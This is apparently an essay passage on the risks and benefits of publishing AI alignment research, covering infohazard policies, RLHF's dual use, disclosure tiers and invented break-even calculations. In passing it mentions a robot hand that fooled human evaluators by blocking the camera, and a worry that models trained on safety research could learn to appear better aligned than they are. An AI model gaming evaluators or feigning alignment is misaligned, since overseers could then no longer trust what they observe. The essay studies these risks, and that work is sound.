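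Experiments were a particular worry. To test whether an AI system keeps its values while it improves itself, researchers might build a small self-improving system in a closed environment. But anything they learned about making self-improvement work would also help someone with no interest in safety.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, raised a similar concern. A system that could analyse its own workings might explain its actions, but it might also find ways to make itself more capable. Some forum writers concluded that almost any insight about AI was risky to share, because far more people and money were going into building a superintelligence of any kind than into building an aligned one.

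One participant proposed that researchers stop publishing once they felt they were making progress, and from then on work only with people who had signed confidentiality agreements. This participant accepted that research would slow down and asked for better ideas. Another hoped that alignment methods would make systems more capable, since aligned systems might then advance faster than unaligned ones. However, people who did such work would be leading the AI race and would have to take on the responsibilities that come with that position.

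Forum writers called this kind of dangerous knowledge an "infohazard". Some later preferred "exfohazard", because "infohazard" can also mean information that harms the person who learns it.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) turned these worries into rules for an organisation. Conjecture was an alignment company with links to EleutherAI, a group that develops language models in the open. Conjecture expected some of its employees to discover ways to make AI more capable while doing alignment research, and wanted to stop those discoveries from spreading.

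Under Conjecture's policy, every project is secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while private projects are open to named groups. A new technical project that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret. Before anyone publishes information from a private project, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders have to agree. Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including its senior leaders.

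The policy uses a calculation to explain why so few people should know each secret. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do so is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. That falls to 21% if each employee's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. The calculation assumes that one person's lapse doesn't make another's more likely, but the general point holds even if it does.

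Conjecture's policy is narrower than its title suggests. It applies only to information that could speed up the development of AGI, and all five of its examples concern training networks faster. One example is letting outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in a published technique, since this would draw attention to it. A reward model that someone could reverse, or a method that a censor could use unchanged, would therefore fall outside the policy unless it also made AI more capable. Conjecture says it would have to extend the rules explicitly to hide anything else.

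### Open methods and closed weights

The contrast between alignment methods and models goes back to OpenAI's earliest decisions. In its 2018 charter, the company predicted that it would publish less of its ordinary research as safety and security concerns grew, but that sharing safety research would become more important. OpenAI quoted this passage when it announced that it was withholding GPT-2.

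OpenAI acted on both parts of the prediction in 2019. That September, while still withholding the largest GPT-2 for fear of misuse, it published the work of Ziegler and colleagues on training GPT-2 from human preferences. The paper described a method for controlling what a text generator writes, and a bug that had made the method run in reverse.

This may have been consistent. A spammer could have used the full GPT-2 on the day of its release, whereas using the method required labellers, computing power and a good model to start from. Other developers also needed to know about the bug so they could look for similar ones.

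Later developers followed much the same pattern. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers explained their method and acknowledged its dual use. Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are also free for anyone to use, but neither company releases the weights of its most capable models. The pattern may well resemble the one in the papers Happe and Cito reviewed, although an agent built to break into computers is already an attack tool, while a document about honesty would need a lot of work to become one.

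Few developers published their reward models in the early years of RLHF, and Anthropic released its constitution only after a document about Claude's values had leaked. Neither case is good evidence that anyone feared inversion, since companies have commercial reasons to keep their tools to themselves, and Anthropic later made the text freely available.

Public decisions also show only part of what laboratories do. OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2, but a company could withhold a dangerous alignment result without saying so. Even Conjecture, which published its rules, asked its staff not to reveal how many secret projects it had.

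Unlike existing publication policies, one meant to prevent inversion would have to focus less on training speed and more on accurate reward models for specific harms, detailed rankings of bad answers, and the weights of a model from before and after preference training. Developers of open-weight models often release both sets of weights together, and researchers compare them to study what preference training changes.

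## Whether publishing alignment methods raises or lowers risk

A published alignment method reaches both careful developers and people who would misuse it. Whether publication raises or lowers risk depends on how much each group gains that it would not have had otherwise. For misusers, this gain is called counterfactual uplift. It is almost zero for those who would soon have worked out the method themselves and for those who cannot use it.

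Shevlane and Dafoe set out the factors that determine whether publishing research does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others prevent misuse. They left out the wider benefits of science and said little about accidents. Most alignment methods are meant to make systems behave as intended, so a full assessment also has to count the accidents those methods prevent.

### What a misuser gains

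A misuser might get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it or hearing about it from other misusers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging how likely this is only by the most capable actors. A state with strong AI companies could perhaps have developed preference training by itself, but most criminals could not. Few people outside the research community could have come up with a new method, but many can rebuild one from a paper. The idea of reversing a reward is obvious, though, so publishing it gives misusers much less than publishing an accurate reward model would.

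Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They think researchers should ignore the argument, sometimes made, that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, nobody would ever hold anything back. Their advice suits a field that can coordinate, but a single laboratory achieves little by withholding work that its rivals are certain to publish.

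Whether someone can misuse published research also depends on whether he finds and understands it, what else he needs, and how easily a protective tool can be turned into a harmful one. A paper on preference training is far from enough by itself to produce a harmful model. A reward model is easy to convert, at least in principle, while some other knowledge can hardly be converted at all. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge, which helps a country build a bomb but does not help it build a better bunker.

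Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it. For an alignment method, this probably means a small group with some machine learning experience and a downloaded open-weight model. A large state is above the zone, and a lone fraudster is below it and would do better with an uncensored model somebody else has already made. A small honest company is also in the zone, so the readers who make publication worthwhile have much the same skills and resources as those who make it dangerous.

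### What defenders gain

Defenders can adopt a published method, and they can also learn from the publication that a danger exists. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that such a warning is redundant when a technology has a single obvious misuse. A warning that people can reverse rewards therefore adds little. The work on emergent misalignment was a more useful warning, since even the researchers who discovered the effect had been studying something else.

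A warning helps only if somebody can repair the weakness. Software is usually easy to repair because companies can send customers a fix automatically. Locks are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and he knew of no simple and fully effective remedy except replacing the whole system with one that had no master key. Alignment research exposes weaknesses of both kinds. A company that runs a closed model can repair the copy on its servers for all its customers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it.

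Some of the weaknesses are social. Criminals once used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no software update could remove and few people would want to give up. Someone who redirects a chatbot to mislead its users exploits their ordinary trust in the same way.

Detection is only a partial answer. When the researchers who built Grover, a fake-news generator, removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the researchers retrained the detector on many of them. A detector can also be too expensive to run or raise too many false alarms.

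The large technology companies that often have to defend against misuse are also the most likely to have made a discovery already, so publishing it may teach them little. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing about AI research in general, with text generation as a main example. The balance should be better for alignment methods, because their main use is protective, but nobody has measured the quantities that determine how much better.

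### A break-even calculation

Invented numbers can at least show how these quantities interact. Suppose that 30% of developers would adopt a new alignment method if its inventors did not publish it, and 90% if they did. The expected harm from accidents is 10 units without the method, and the method cuts this by a fifth, or 2 units, when everybody uses it. Publishing raises adoption by 60 percentage points, so it prevents

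0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units

A misuser would find the method anyway with probability q. Once he has it, there is a 5% chance that he attempts harm, and the attempt causes 100 units more harm than he could have done without the method. Publishing makes a difference only if he would not have found it, so the expected cost is

0.05 × 100 × (1 − q) = 5(1 − q) units

Publishing lowers risk if 1.2 is greater than 5(1 − q), so q must be greater than 0.76. The inventors would have to be fairly confident that the misuser would get the method anyway, even though he is unlikely to try to use it.

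The result depends heavily on how much extra harm an attempt causes. At 1,000 units, q would have to exceed 0.976 for publishing to lower risk. Below 24 units, publishing would lower risk even if the misuser had no other way to find the method. Inversion often adds little harm, because an obedient model is more useful to most misusers than an inverted one. It could add a lot when the model predicts one specific danger, as the drug generator's toxicity model did.

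The calculation also treats all misusers as one person. Suppose instead that there are ten, who together still have a 5% chance of attempting harm and who share whatever they find. If they search independently, each needs only about a 13% chance of finding the method for the group's chance to reach 76%, because 1 − 0.867¹⁰ is about 0.76. But if they are all waiting for the same leak, the group's chance stays near 13%, because either all of them get the method or none do. An estimate of how many people might discover a method is therefore of little use without an estimate of how much their chances depend on one another.

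Withholding a method usually delays misusers instead of stopping them. Suppose the figures cover five years, with harm spread evenly, and the misuser is certain to find the method after t years. Publishing then adds only the harm he could do before that, or 5 × t/5 = t units. It reduces total harm if he would have found the method within about 14 months. But if developers would also reach 90% adoption after d years without publication, publishing prevents only 0.24 × d units. It then reduces total harm only if d is more than about four times t.

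### When adoption does not reduce harm

The gain of 1.2 units assumes that wider adoption makes accidents less harmful. Guest and colleagues describe three ways alignment work might fail to reduce that harm, besides a principal having bad intentions.

In the dangerous valley problem, alignment makes a system just safe enough for a developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a system benefits its developer by 5 units and society as a whole, including the developer, by 10. An accident would harm society by 100 units, of which the developer would bear 20.

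| Chance of an accident | Expected result for developer if released | Expected result for society if released | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −3 | −30 | No |
| 15% | +2 | −5 | Yes |
| 5% | +4 | +5 | Yes |

An alignment method that cuts the chance of an accident from 40% to 15% makes society worse off, because the developer releases the system at 15% but would not have released it at 40%. A method that cuts the chance to 5% makes society better off. In the first case, the gain from publishing is negative, so publishing isn't worthwhile at any value of q. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend changing the developer's decision, for example by giving regulators the power to block a release, rather than doing less alignment research.

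The false sense of security problem arises when people believe systems are safer than they are. In one early experiment, a robot hand learning to grasp an object placed itself between the camera and the object, and human evaluators thought it had succeeded. A method can also work well on current systems but fail on more capable ones. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not use RLHF effectively on its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, in early 2023. Sydney's obvious misbehaviour made more people aware of the problem without causing much harm, whereas a better-behaved version might have reassured them too soon.

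Publishing an alignment method may give regulators unjustified confidence in every system that uses it, but it also makes the method easier for outsiders to criticise. Guest and colleagues want researchers to state whether they expect a method to keep working as systems become more capable, which requires disclosing that the method exists.

Alignment work might speed up dangerous capabilities more than it improves safeguards, a form of spillover called the relative progress problem. It can make models more useful, and a more useful model brings in money to fund its successors and helps researchers build them. Occasionally an insight from alignment research advances capabilities directly, as when one team credited interpretability research with inspiring a way to let models handle longer texts. Guest and colleagues doubt that such insights matter much, because so many people are already trying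 to make AI more capable. The argument that alignment work increases sales is more serious, and RLHF is the main example.

### The dispute over RLHF

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends the RLHF work he and others did at OpenAI. He argues that researchers had to get a basic method working before they could study its failures and develop better ones. He thinks the commercial effect was small, because companies could have got similar results by other means and would eventually have developed RLHF themselves. Holding RLHF back might also have hidden how capable the models already were and made later progress more sudden. He does not count every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment.

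In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic disputed the claim about commerce. The critic estimated that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and made it easy for many more people to use, and that people had not appreciated how far language models had come since GPT-3. He thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

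OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on outputs that human reviewers rated highly and a later one trained by RLHF. Christiano considered the later model only modestly better, but the two may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic pointed to Sydney, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF and which the critic thought too badly behaved to sell. That would suggest the alternatives to RLHF were much worse, but the account of Sydney's training was an outsider's guess, and one bad product cannot show what a more careful company would have achieved.

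The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that this was possible, and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment because more of it went directly towards building AGI. The critic also saw a small chance that competition between companies would make the effect much larger.

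Another commenter argued that the alignment researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner or in a different way, and that one has to weigh a harmful side effect against the benefits. This answers the dilemma well, but it doesn't show whether the benefits outweighed the harm. Christiano also thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic replied that Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have held back if somebody had persuaded him of the commercial consequences.

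Much of this dispute is about the release of ChatGPT rather than the publication of RLHF, which OpenAI had described years earlier. According to the critic, Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT appeared, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. If that is right, publishing the method did not lead many companies to adopt it until a successful product showed its value. In the break-even calculation, publication alone might then raise adoption by much less than 60 percentage points, at least for a few years. The same delay would probably apply to many misusers.

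### Caution and its costs

A newcomer to alignment research urged others on a forum to think harder before publishing. The author feared that well-meant work might help capabilities more than alignment, or might partly align a system and so make an outcome with enormous suffering more likely. The author suggested comparing a project's likely effects on alignment and capabilities, and showing it to someone more experienced when in doubt.

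Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that people new to the field already worried far too much about this. He said that the questions in such an assessment are extremely hard even for experts, and that having to ask a senior researcher for approval would make many people, including him, too anxious to publish at all. Another reader thought the field had sped up AI capabilities but agreed with Nanda, because the danger came mainly from experienced people with promising ideas. The author objected that publication is irreversible, but later added a note largely accepting Nanda's criticism. The note said that the author had been too new to judge how dangerous research might be, and had made less progress by trying never to advance capabilities even slightly.

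The break-even calculation supports Nanda. If a beginner's method has only a 1% chance of mattering to anybody, the expected gain from publishing falls from 1.2 units to 0.012 and the expected loss falls in proportion, so the break-even value of q is still 0.76. But the assessment takes just as much time and causes just as much worry. A careful review is therefore worthwhile only for work that has a real chance of being important, which usually comes from people who can easily get expert advice.

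Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues for much more openness. Most AI research shows that a system can do something, whereas a safety claim is that a system will not do something, even under pressure. Showing this takes repeated attempts to disprove it, preferably by people who did not make the claim. Navaie therefore wants researchers to register their plans in advance and release their code, data and models, with documented exceptions for dangerous material. He also wants at least one independent and hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim.

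In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team test of its central claim, and only one met his standard for transparency. The sample is small and he coded it alone, so he presents the results as indicative. The count would also miss any later checks, since a paper can't cite work that appears after it. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that publication leads to scrutiny. Others can check a published method only if its authors release enough detail and someone has a reason to do the work.

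Disclosure is also useful for methods that companies already apply to their products. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, details of how a company carried out RLHF can reveal risks that an auditor should consider. For example, an outsider who knows nothing about the labellers cannot tell whether a model learned their bad habits, as OpenAI's early summarisation models did when they copied whole sentences.

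More recently, *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* argued for caution on the grounds that future models will train on published safety research and might learn from it how to appear better aligned than they are.

### What is riskiest to publish

A project usually produces several things that researchers can publish separately. Shevlane and Dafoe note that each helps different people. An insight helps skilled people who had nearly reached it, code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights help people who could not afford the training. Applying this to alignment research gives a rough ranking. Nobody has measured the uplift, so the last column is a judgement.

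| Output | Misusers who gain most | Likely counterfactual uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Skilled groups that had missed it | Usually very low |
| Method | Groups with their own model, data and training experience | Low |
| Code | Groups that could not rebuild the method from a paper | Low to moderate |
| Preference dataset or reward model | Groups that could not afford to collect the judgements | Moderate, and higher for detailed data on one specific harm |
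| Model organism | Groups that can run a model but not train one well | Anywhere from negligible to high, depending on the flaw |
| Weights of a capable model | Anyone who can run the model or pay for a little further training | High |

The table's order has exceptions. Publishing an idea that only a handful of people could have had helps even very capable misusers. Model organisms belong near the bottom of the table only if researchers have given a strong model a dangerous flaw. One whose only flaw is that it flatters people is no use to a misuser. A preference dataset about writing style is also harmless.

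Other researchers usually turn a published idea into code and then into a finished model, which lowers the skill needed to misuse it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a line of research by what is likely to follow from it. For example, when OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, some critics objected that propagandists could not control what it wrote about, but later models, including Grover, soon made generated text easier to direct.

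Ranking these materials by benefit gives a different order from ranking them by risk. Developers who want to make their own systems safer mostly need the method, which is less risky to publish. Researchers trying to replicate the results also need the data, the reward model and sometimes the weights, which are riskier. The case for publishing the method is therefore strong for most alignment research, and the harder decision is whether to release the materials others would need to check it.

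### Sharing with vetted groups

Guest and colleagues suggest that when a finding could also speed up dangerous capabilities, researchers consider sharing it only with people who are working on safeguards for powerful AI. They note that Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had said they intended to help with such exchanges. Researchers could share a reward model trained on detailed rankings of harmful answers in the same way.

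Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure. Researchers can publish everything, publish a version with the dangerous details removed, give sensitive material only to vetted replicators, or immediately announce that the material exists but delay its release. He compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish a trial's plan and safety results but keep the drug's recipe secret.

Under the invented numbers, sharing the method with vetted groups is the best of the three options over a wide range of q. Suppose sharing raises adoption from 30% to 70%, which prevents 0.8 units of harm, and there is a 20% chance that the method leaks to the misuser. The risk of a leak then adds 1 − q units of expected harm. Sharing is therefore better than complete secrecy when q is above 0.2, and full publication is better than sharing only when q is above 0.9.

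But the calculation assumes that the method works equally well no matter how few people examine it. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricted sharing makes a finding harder for others to scrutinise and build on, and they think it will often be the wrong choice. Suppose that, without outside critics, a fault goes unnoticed and the method prevents only half as much harm. Restricted sharing then prevents 0.4 units and loses most of its advantage, because it is the best option only when q is between 0.6 and 0.8.

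Someone has to choose the members of the vetted group. Established laboratories and government institutes are easy to approve, while a student, a researcher in a poor country or a critic of the company may find it hard to qualify. Small developers in the Goldilocks zone, who would gain most from publication, are likely to be left out for the same reason. A company could also reject a reviewer because it expected an unfavourable result.

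Navaie proposes making each restriction open to challenge. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and usually an outside expert would have to describe who might misuse the material and how much harm they could do, consider milder measures, and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. A public record would list the kinds of material withheld and who approved withholding them, and a second committee would review the case if anyone objected. This would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy. However, critics would have to challenge decisions about material they had not seen, and small research groups might struggle to find the reviewers.

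### How much time withholding buys

Edwards and Emberson reported in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months. Keeping a model's weights private may therefore delay a misuser only until somebody else releases a model of similar ability. In the five-year calculation, a four-month delay prevents about 0.33 units of harm. Publishing prevents 1.2 units if developers would otherwise have gone without the method for all five years. If they would have gone without it for only four months, publishing prevents just 0.08 units, and it is better to wait. The two options break even if developers would have gone without the method for about 17 months.

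The four-month figure measures how far open-weight models lag behind, and an alignment method might stay secret for more or less time than that. The figure also comes from a period when most alignment methods were public, so developers of open-weight models could use them immediately. If companies had kept more of their methods secret, the gap might have been wider, in which case withholding methods would delay other developers by more than four months.

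AI systems may shorten that time. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described AI systems that devise alignment methods. If such systems become widely available and reliable, a group that can apply a method will often be able to have an AI system invent one, which raises q and leaves fewer people in the Goldilocks zone. Honest developers could do the same, so they would depend less on publication. The companies with the best closed models would probably have the advantage for a while, since they could use those models for this research first and refuse suspicious requests from outsiders.

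Automating alignment research would not much change which outputs are riskiest to publish. A system that can devise a training method still needs human judgements or another source of values to train on, and someone who wants to misuse a model but has no computing power gains more from finished weights than from any number of new methods. But automation would make keeping ideas secret less useful, because more people could arrive at them independently.

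A four-month delay can still be valuable if defenders can use the time. A company can repair a closed model or train a better detector in a few weeks. But four months is too short to change how people decide whom to trust on the phone, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, however long the delay.
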